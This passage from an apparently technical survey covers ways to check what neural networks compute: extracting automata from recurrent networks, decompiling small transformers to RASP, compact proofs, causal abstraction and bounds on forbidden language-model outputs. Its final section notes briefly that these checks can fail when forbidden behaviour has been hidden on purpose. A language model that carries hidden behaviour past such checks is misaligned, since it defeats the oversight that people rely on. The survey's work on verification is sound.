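L* needs counterexamples to learn other languages. Suppose the number of a's must be a multiple of three. The teacher rejects "a" and "aa", so L* again finds only two states and proposes an automaton that accepts just the strings with no a's. The teacher might return "aaa" as a counterexample. This shows that "a" and "aa" belong in different states, because adding an a to the first gives a rejected string and adding an a to the second gives an accepted one. L* then adds the suffix "a" to its table, which separates the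 two prefixes and gives the third state.

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that this process is efficient. Each counterexample adds at least one state, and L* never creates more states than the smallest correct automaton has. So if that automaton has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries. The final automaton is exactly right if the teacher answers every equivalence query correctly.

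### A recurrent network as the teacher

A *recurrent network* reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained recurrent networks as teachers for L*. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string.

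For equivalence queries, they divide the possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. The program then compares this automaton with the one that L* proposed:

1. Put all hidden states in a single region.
2. Explore strings, starting with the shortest, and record which region and which L* state each one reaches.
3. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
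4. If one region matches two different L* states, find a suffix that should lead to different answers from those two states. Run the network on both strings with the suffix added. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, return that string. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start exploring again.
5. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept the L* automaton.

In practice, the first split creates many regions at once, because the check could otherwise accept a very small, wrong automaton.

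Every counterexample is real, since the network itself has classified the string. Acceptance is weaker evidence because the program infers how a region behaves from one hidden state in it, and other hidden states in the same region may behave differently. The merged networks of Elboher and colleagues overestimate the original on every input, but these regions have no such guarantee. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prove equivalence. In 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language of the training data 36 times, but it once accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

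The method is also a good way to find a network's mistakes. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction revealed that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. When they answered the equivalence queries with random strings instead, they found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

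The extraction never produced a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The next step ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network had learned.

### What random strings can establish

Random strings from a known source can still give a guarantee. Angluin (1988) showed in *Queries and Concept Learning* that such strings can replace equivalence queries if a small rate of disagreement is acceptable.

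Suppose an automaton and a network disagree on more than a fraction p of the strings from some source. The chance that they agree on one random string is then less than 1 − p. For n independent strings, the chance that they agree on all of them is less than:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

This is at most δ when:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 4,605.2, which rounds up to 4,606 strings. If the two systems agree on all 4,606, then with 99% confidence they disagree on at most one string in a thousand. The required number of strings doesn't depend on the size of the network or the automaton.

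L* may make several equivalence queries, each of which could accept a wrong automaton. One way to keep the total failure probability below δ is to allow δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on. The tenth round then needs 11,537 fresh strings.

The guarantee allows some disagreement, so a system that handles a million strings a day could still differ from its automaton on a thousand of them. Lowering the allowed disagreement rate, p, to one in a billion would require testing 4.6 billion strings. The guarantee also covers only the source that the strings came from, and no source can give every string of every length the same probability. For example, a test on strings of up to 30 letters does not cover longer ones.

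Rare faults are also easy to miss. Suppose a network counts a's correctly except in strings that contain one particular sequence of 20 letters. About one in 95,000 random 30-letter strings of a's and b's contains that sequence, so a test on 4,606 such strings would miss the fault about 95% of the time.

The strings must also play no part in building either system. Weiss and colleagues cite a network by Gorman and Sproat that made no errors on 2.2 million development examples but a few on 240,000 new ones. If the development examples had been a fair test, the bound would put the error rate below about two in a million, which would make several errors in the new set unlikely. But developers use such examples to choose between versions of a network, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence than the bound implies.

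### Why no algorithm can always decide

A slower, exact algorithm cannot always replace sampling. A recurrent language model assigns a probability to every string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such model with one hidden layer of ReLUs and rational weights, whether it gives the same probabilities as a given probabilistic automaton, whose transitions have probabilities attached.

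The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). An exact fraction can have any number of digits, so a single neuron can store unlimited information, and a network can imitate any program.

Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that imitates a program and generates strings of the single letter a. While the program runs, the network gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the string. If the program stops, a neuron switches from 0 to 1, and the probability of another a rises to ⅔. The network is therefore equivalent to a one-state automaton that always gives ½ and ½ exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. No algorithm can always compute a distance between the two systems either, because the distance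 is 0 only when they are equivalent.

Comparing only strings up to a given length leaves finitely many cases, but this version of the problem is EXP-hard, so the worst cases take exponential time. The length limit can be very large because it is written in binary, where each extra digit doubles it.

If a network's probabilities over all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the network and the automaton. It goes through the strings until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each system. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either system, so no remaining difference can exceed c. This can take a very long time, and the problem is still NP-hard when string length is limited. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always tell whether a ReLU network's probabilities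 add up to 1.

A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network running on one has finitely many hidden states and is a finite automaton. The proof of undecidability no longer applies, but the automaton is far too large to search. A hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁶³. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the NP-hardness result holds even for networks with very few bits per number. They leave open whether equivalence is undecidable for networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid instead of ReLUs.

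### Turning a transformer into a short program

Most current language models are transformers, which have no single hidden state that passes from symbol to symbol. At each position, a transformer uses *attention* to take a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. RASP is a family of programming languages built around the same operations. A "select" step scores the positions to read from, an "aggregate" step averages the values at those positions, and other steps transform the result at each position separately.

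Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract such programs from small transformers with one to four layers, built like the language model GPT-2. Their method works as follows:

1. Translate the whole transformer into a RASP program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers.
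2. Remove as many lines as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the transformer's.
3. Replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple named operations, such as "select positions where the two symbols are equal", wherever the predictions still match.

The first step comes with a proof of exact equivalence. The proof assumes that *layer normalisation*, which divides the values at each position by a measure of their spread, can use a constant divisor instead without changing the output. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues accept this replacement if predictions still match on at least 90% of inputs, so the exact result doesn't carry over to the trained networks.

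The full translation is also too long to read. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string, the translation of a one-layer transformer had 56 lines and that of a four-layer transformer had 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to the same kind of three-line program, which computes each symbol's share of the string and outputs the symbol with the largest share.

Another program copies a list in which no number appears twice. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, the transformer must output the list again. The program first labels each position with the number before it. After it outputs 14, it looks for the position labelled 14, finds 23 there, and outputs 23.

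A third program checks brackets nested up to four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. Attention produces averages, so the program knows only what share of the string each symbol makes up. But every string begins with exactly one start marker, whose share reveals the length. The program allows another opening bracket only if:

share of a − share of b < 4 × share of the start marker

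This is the same as requiring that fewer than four brackets are open.

### Which transformers become programs

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested whether the transformers still worked on strings of up to 150. They considered an extraction successful if some program matched the transformer on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. A match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

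| Tasks | Number | A transformer worked on longer strings | Successful extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Extraction failed on every task where even the best transformer failed on longer strings. One of these tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. L* learns this two-state language in five membership queries. The best transformer got 93.9% right at the training lengths and 63.2% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, where guessing would give about 50%. For a related language that requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton from a recurrent network in under two seconds, while the best transformer's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 21.6% on the longest strings.

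Huang and colleagues see the failed extractions as evidence that transformers that don't generalise have no short program inside them. The link between generalising and yielding a program is strong but not exact. They trained ten transformers, with different random starting weights, on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On one copying task, all ten worked on longer strings but only seven yielded a program. On another task, none met the standard on longer strings, yet two yielded a program. The method also failed for brackets nested up to three deep, although it succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the task is too complicated for a short program.

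Huang and colleagues tested six transformers that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor beyond them. Comparing predictions only on strings of up to 50 symbols allowed them to extract programs from three of the six. The other three still yielded no program, even though their answers at those lengths were nearly always right.

The final programs are therefore tested surrogates, and 90% agreement is weak grounds for applying a proof about a program to its transformer. Huang and colleagues pick the shortest program that reaches 90%, so it may differ from its transformer on up to one in ten random inputs. Even if someone proved that the bracket program never allows a fifth open bracket, the transformer might still allow one, just as a network can break a rule proved only for its extracted decision tree.

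Two systems can also agree on outputs but work in different ways. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 transformers that detect whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. All were at least 96% accurate, but some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. Sun and Toneva could tell these methods apart by comparing the transformers' internal values.

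Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a short RASP program, because its training text is so varied. But they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found the copying program's mechanism in real language models.

### From attention to a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a method that bounds the error mathematically. A *weighted automaton* has a number on each move. It multiplies the numbers along each path a string can take and adds the products, so it can represent probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers.

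The first stage turns a single layer of attention into a recurrent network. Attention computes a weighted average:

(w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

A recurrent network can keep running totals of a weighted average's numerator and denominator. This would be exact, but each weight depends on the last symbol in the string, which the network hasn't read yet. The construction assumes that symbol is known from the start. In a one-layer model without position information, a network could instead keep separate totals for every possible last symbol, but it would need a much larger hidden state. The published formula also divides by the denominator twice, so one division should be removed. For example, when the weights are equal and add up to 2, the formula gives ½ as the average of 1 and 1.

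The second stage builds a table of prefixes and suffixes, as L* does, but fills it with the recurrent network's numerical outputs. For the language with an even number of a's, writing 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject" gives:

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| aa | 1 | 0 |

The table's *rank* is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. Here it is 2, so a weighted automaton needs two states. For a trained network, the rank may be very large, so Agarwal and colleagues approximate the table with one of lower rank. They bound the automaton's error on each string up to a chosen length by a multiple of the approximation error in the table. If the original table's rank is low enough, the automaton is exact on those strings.

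The guarantee is much weaker for strings longer than the chosen length. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the total error over all strings, but their argument holds only if the automaton gives long strings little total weight, and fitting it to short strings doesn't ensure that.

The table also grows exponentially with the maximum string length. With two letters and strings of up to 10 symbols, it has 2,047 rows. Language models read tokens, which are words and word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of up to three tokens give about 125 trillion rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not implemented the method on a real transformer, and they describe this growth as the main barrier.

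They also propose a test for models whose weights are secret. It draws strings from the model and checks whether their distribution is close to that of a given weighted automaton. As stated, the test should accept when the distance is just below a threshold and reject when it is just above, but no fixed number of samples can reliably separate two distances that are almost equal. A workable version would accept below a third of the threshold, reject above the threshold, and could do either in between. Even then, the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible strings. The 4,606 strings in the earlier calculation did not depend on that number, because that calculation compares two systems' answers to the same string, whereas this test has to estimate how often the model produces each string.

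## Explanations of small transformers turned into proofs

Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers into RASP programs, but the programs match their transformers only on samples, so a proof about a program is not a proof about its transformer. An explanation of how a network works can still help with a proof about the network itself by showing which parts of the calculation matter and which inputs a verifier can treat together.

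*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal values. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. They used small transformers trained to output the largest of K input numbers.

### How the transformer finds the largest number

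Each transformer has one layer with a single set of attention weights. In the main experiments, it reads four numbers from 0 to 63, t₁ to t₄, and answers at the last position. The score of each possible answer c is:

score(c) = w₁·out(t₁, c) + … + w₄·out(t₄, c) + direct(t₄, c)

The attention pathway sets the weights w₁ to w₄, which add up to 1. The output pathway, "out", determines how much each number raises the score of each answer. The direct pathway lets the last number affect the scores without attention.

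Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. They all worked in much the same way. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the output pathway mostly raises the score of the number being attended to. The direct pathway and the order of the numbers have little effect. For the input 5, 9, 20, 19, the number 20 gets about 77% of the attention and 19 gets nearly all the rest, so 20 should get the highest score.

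### Replacing a list of inputs with bounds

The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. If v is the number of possible values and d is the width of the model's internal vectors, the cost is proportional to:

v^(K+1) × K × d

Adding a fifth number to the input makes the proof require 80 times as much computation, and doubling v makes it require 32 times as much. Gross and colleagues could check inputs of at most four numbers this way.

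A cheaper proof uses the fact that the score is a sum. Take the input 7, 3, 20, 12, and ignore order for now. After multiplying by a positive factor, the lead of 20 over any wrong answer has the form:

c + s(7) + s(3)

Here c comes from the largest number and the last number, and s(7) and s(3) come from the other two. Suppose the model is right on 7, 7, 20, 12 and on 3, 3, 20, 12. Then:

c + 2s(7) > 0 and c + 2s(3) > 0

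Averaging the two gives c + s(7) + s(3) > 0, so the model is also right on 7, 3, 20, 12. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. The computation required grows with v³.

To get below v³, the proof can't go through every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get very little attention, so the proof groups them and assumes the worst output from the group. It also bounds some pathways separately, which can lose a lot of precision. Suppose one pathway contributes −10 and another +10 when the last number is 8, and both contribute 0 otherwise. They always cancel, but their separate minimums add to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one pathway to the other before taking the minimums. This raised the average proved accuracy from 34.9% to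 70.2%.

They built 102 proof strategies in total and also tested the approach on 604 models with other values of K. The table gives averages over the 151 main models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers and bound pathways separately | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
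| Also simplify the attention pathway | 4.2 million | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the direct pathway | 2.1 million | 61.0% |

Understanding the model reduces the compute a proof needs, but most of the saving comes from the transformer's design. The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and it relies mainly on the three pathways, which every model of this design has. The third proof relies more on what the models learned. It takes only 16 times less compute than the second and proves an accuracy 25 percentage points lower.

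The last two proofs save no further computation at this size. Gross and colleagues had no short description of how the output pathway copies numbers, so they still had to multiply its matrices in full.

These proofs also guarantee less than the ACAS Xu proofs, which cover every input in a region. A proof of 95.31% accuracy leaves about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average.

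### Small errors that add up

The attention pathway is a product of several matrices, and this product is almost entirely a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. By a standard measure, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can treat the pattern exactly and bound everything else as an error.

The difficulty comes when a proof simplifies the matrices separately before multiplying them. Each simplification leaves out many small terms with no known pattern, which Gross and colleagues call *structureless* errors. These terms mostly cancel in the trained model, but without a reason why they cancel, the proof has to assume that they all add up in the same direction.

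Suppose a step adds 10,000 leftover terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 1 in size, but the worst case is 100. Another step of the same kind could increase the ratio of the worst case to the typical size by another factor of 100.

When Gross and colleagues simplified the attention matrices separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper models, even for someone who understood those models' main mechanisms. They suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case, but such arguments would not be proofs in the usual sense.

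### Addition around a clock

The models that find the largest number have no ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with 512 of them. These models add two numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours, and get every pair right.

Earlier research had found that such networks represent numbers as angles and give each answer c a score based on cos(k(a + b − c)), where k sets how fast the angle turns. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Researchers did not know how the ReLU neurons produced it. Yip and colleagues found that they approximate this integral over φ from −π to π:

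∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The curves in the error calculation are never steeper than 2, so the error at any point is at most twice its distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these maximum errors gives one limit that holds for every a, b and c, without running the model on all 3,481 pairs.

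For the main model, the limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k, while the actual error was 3–5%. A naive calculation gives a limit of 85%, so the explanation helps, but the limit is still far above the actual error. It also covers only this step and doesn't prove that the final answers are right. Yip and colleagues think the limit is loose because errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they don't know how to account for this efficiently.

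### Testing rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations. Their networks combine two shuffles of five objects into one. There are 120 possible shuffles and therefore 14,400 pairs. Two earlier studies had explained the same kind of network in different ways. Wu and colleagues found further structure that connects the two, then turned their explanation into a proof:

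1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count each pair of shuffles for which the lead is larger than the difference.

This is the surrogate argument with a proved bound on the error. The idealised network is symmetric, so the right answer has the same lead for every pair, and a single run is enough to find that lead. The proof holds even if the explanation is wrong, although a wrong explanation makes the difference in step 3 larger and the proved accuracy lower.

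Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair, and it established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For many of the others it proved nothing. The researchers looked inside the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from the explanation in one of two ways, so the failed proofs had revealed gaps in their understanding.

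They also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, and it gave 0% for every network. Their translation of the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic, so this result doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

Saving a second and a half has no practical value, so these proofs are mainly useful for testing explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of the criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the shuffle networks.

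### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Many explanations begin with a *circuit*, a part of the network that seems to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting the rest of the network to fixed values, such as zero, and comparing outputs on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a proof instead of sample inputs.

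They join the full network G and a copy of the circuit C so that both receive the same input, as in a miter. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their scores differ by at most δ for every input in a region:

‖C(x) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the region

To find a small circuit, the program starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier can still prove the condition without it.

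Hadad and colleagues tested this on image networks of the kind used in the verifier competition, including a residual network for CIFAR-10. The regions were small neighbourhoods around chosen images. Circuit size is the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of convolutional filters for the others. Each filter detects one pattern across an image.

| Images | Average circuit size from sampling | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size of proved circuit | Average time for proved circuit |
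|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

About half to nine-tenths of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits needed, on average, at most about three more components than the sampled ones, but sampling took less than a second.

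The choice of fixed values matters too, because the rest of the network may never output zeros in normal use. In a second test, Hadad and colleagues let these values vary across everything the rest of the network could output for inputs in a region. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zeros or average values passed this test.

Removing components one at a time can also leave some that could be removed together. Suppose a circuit computes x₂ xor x₁ xor x₁. Removing either copy of x₁ changes the output, but removing both doesn't, because the circuit's output always equals x₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to pass both tests and the regions meet certain conditions, because adding components then never breaks a valid circuit.

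A proved circuit is a surrogate whose proved ε is δ. The verifier must analyse both the full network and the circuit to establish δ, so finding the circuit doesn't reduce the computation needed for the first proof.

### Matching internal states to an algorithm

A circuit shows where a calculation happens but not what algorithm it carries out. *Causal abstraction* makes claims about the algorithm precise. Like the proof of seL4, it relates the states of a detailed system to those of a simpler one. It also requires the two systems to agree after an *intervention*, which overwrites an internal value and lets the calculation continue.

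Let τ be the map from network states to algorithm states. For each permitted change i to the network, let ω(i) be the corresponding change to the algorithm. The condition is:

τ(network state after change i) = algorithm state after change ω(i)

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The algorithm reads four bits, checks whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, and outputs 1 if the two checks give the same result. The network's first two neurons are:

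h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

These are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so the map translates "h₁ = h₂" as "the first check succeeded". Two more neurons do the same for x₃ and x₄.

On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first check succeeds and the second fails, so the algorithm outputs 0. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the input 1, 0, 1, 0, on which the first check fails, then both checks fail and the algorithm outputs 1. For the abstraction to be correct, the network's output must change in the same way.

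In this example, each of the algorithm's variables has its own neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train an invertible map that rearranges a layer's values so that one or a few new coordinates stand for the variable. They swap those coordinates between two runs, convert the values back and check whether the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The result is usually a success rate on test inputs, not a proof.

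### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test means nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under five assumptions, a map exists that matches any network to any algorithm for the task:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
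- Some setting of each layer produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to represent the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the map can do the computation attributed to the network. Each internal state identifies the input it came from, so the map can use a huge lookup table to find what the algorithm would do on that input and select a state with the right output.

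The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, but experiments suggest that someone can. The researchers used sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave the key to", which should continue with "Ana". With flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to Pythia language models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that had not learned the task.

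One response is to allow only simple maps. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, so they distinguished the trained model from an untrained one. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss that information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

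Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system run a particular program. Under a loose enough mapping, almost any object could count as running one. Geiger and colleagues accept that the mappings must be limited, because loose rules would also allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that researchers should study the question in connection with generalisation and prediction.

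### Why linear maps are not enough

Even a linear map can create a false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with an extra neuron, g, that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no effect on the output. Another internal value, n, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Suppose the values are:

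"the man": g = −1, n = −0.5

"the woman": g = 1, n = −0.5

The model gives both sentences a singular verb. Suppose a linear map replaces g and n with their sum and difference. The man's sentence has sum −1.5 and difference −0.5, and the woman's has sum 0.5 and difference 1.5. If we give the man's sentence the woman's sum and keep its own difference, converting back gives g = 0 and n = 0.5. The verb becomes plural, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

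Sutter and colleagues found false links of this kind in Pythia-1b. They also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which can add two-digit numbers. Using a slightly more flexible version of the usual linear map, they found a direction that seemed to represent carrying the one, because changing it raised or lowered the answer by ten. But accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8% when the two dimensions involved were removed, so the model apparently hardly uses them for addition. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

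A compact proof avoids this problem because an invented mechanism can't raise the proved accuracy above the true accuracy. But the proof is evidence for an explanation only if it takes less computation than running the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation.

### Comparing explanations across larger models

Sun and Toneva have also tested whether larger language models share a method, without first describing it. They alter parts of each model that don't seem to matter for a task, then compare the original model's internal values with those of its altered versions and those of another model. If both comparisons show about the same similarity, the two models probably use the same method.

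When completing sentences with the right name, models had average similarity scores of 0.73 out of 1 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters appeared to use the same method as one with 2.8 billion, so researchers might be able to study the smaller model to understand the larger one. But the scores are estimates from 200 sentences, so a proof about the smaller model would not carry over to the larger one.

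## Rare and hidden forbidden outputs in language models

Accuracy is easy to define for the transformers in the compact proofs, because every input has one right answer. With a language model, people often most want to prove that it never does something, such as explain how to make a bomb. Verifiers cannot yet prove this over all prompts for a model large enough to be useful, so researchers bound or estimate how often a model breaks the rule. These methods can fail if somebody has hidden the forbidden behaviour on purpose.

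### Turning a prohibition into a specification

"Never explains how to make a bomb" is not yet a specification. Somebody has to choose which prompts it covers and what counts as a forbidden answer. Let X be the set of prompts, M(x) the model's answer to prompt x, and H a classifier that returns 1 for a forbidden answer and 0 for any other. The strict version is:

H(M(x)) = 0 for every x in X

This suits a model that always picks the token with the highest score. Programs often pick each token at random instead, according to the model's probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic any string can appear, including the forbidden ones. Unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, the strict version is false, and the most anyone can prove is a limit on the probability:

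Pr[H(M(x)) = 1] ≤ p

The probability of a forbidden output may come from the model's random choices on one fixed prompt, from a random choice of prompt, or from both. A limit proved for one prompt does not apply to other prompts.

The choice of classifier matters just as much. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) allow the classifier H to be a list of banned words, a trained network or a human moderator. A word list is precise but crude. One of their prompts asks for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the list includes Scapy, an ordinary networking package, so an answer that warns that hacking is illegal and then mentions Scapy counts as forbidden.

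A trained classifier may judge outputs better, but it is another network without a specification. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. A proof that a model never writes buggy code in this sense would not rule out bugs that GPT-4 misses.

### Why transformers are harder to verify

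With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Network verifiers normally avoid listing inputs by setting a range for each input number and checking the resulting box of inputs all at once. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, but a box that contains two tokens' lists also contains many points that match no token. The verifier has to prove the property at those points too, and a counterexample there may not correspond to any prompt.

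Attention is also hard to bound tightly. A ReLU network multiplies its activations by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt, first to compute the scores and then to combine the resulting weights with the values at each position. If both factors equal some x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but bounding each factor separately allows a product as low as −1. Softmax also links all the positions, because raising one score lowers every other position's weight.

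Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied how hard the problem is in general. They consider transformer encoders, which read a whole string and return a verdict, and ask whether any string makes a given encoder output 1. A tool that could always verify prohibitions could answer this question too. The answer depends on what the encoder may do:

- With strings of any length and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide the question. The proof encodes a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles must match.
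- If the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, the question is still undecidable.
- With a limit on string length, it is decidable. It is NP-complete if the limit is written as a row of marks, one per symbol, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary.
- With a fixed number of bits per number, as on real hardware, it is decidable for strings of any length but NEXPTIME-hard.

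NEXPTIME-hard problems provably take exponential time in the worst case, whereas the usual argument from NP-completeness depends on an unproved assumption. But the results apply only to verifiers that are both sound and complete. A sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer can still be fast, and Sälzer and colleagues note that all existing transformer verifiers are incomplete.

### The best bound on softmax from separate intervals

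One way to improve an incomplete verifier is to tighten its bounds on softmax. Suppose attention averages three values, 0, 2 and 4, and the exponential of each position's score lies between 1 and 3. Call these exponentials y₁, y₂ and y₃. The output is:

(0y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃) / (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Each position's weight is at least 1/7, since the other two exponentials can both be 3. Bounding the weights separately therefore gives an output of at least 2/7 + 4/7, or about 0.86, but the second and third weights cannot both be 1/7.

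Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that the lowest output always occurs with every score at one end of its range. The positions with the smallest values take their highest scores, and the rest take their lowest. With K positions, the verifier therefore has to compare only K + 1 combinations instead of 2ᴷ. Here the four candidates are 2, 1.2, 1.43 and 2, so the exact minimum is 1.2.

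They also prove that no sound method can get a better bound from the same separate intervals. A verifier could improve on this bound only by using the fact that one input determines all the scores together.

The experiments used image classifiers with a single attention block. One model distinguished the digit 0 from the digit 1, with each image cut into 16 patches. When every pixel could change by up to 3% of its range, the new method proved robustness for 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%. On a more complete attention block that classifies pictures of clothing, with pixel changes of up to 2% and internal vectors of 32 numbers, the new method raised the share of images proved robust from 5.6% to 14.0%, although the model classified 70.8% correctly.

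Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has 32 blocks, and loose bounds in one block widen the bounds that enter the next. The image proofs also cover only small changes to one picture, which is a much narrower claim than that a model never produces a forbidden output for any prompt.

### Probability bounds for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues give up on covering all prompts and bound the probability of a forbidden answer to a single one. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The search works roughly as follows:

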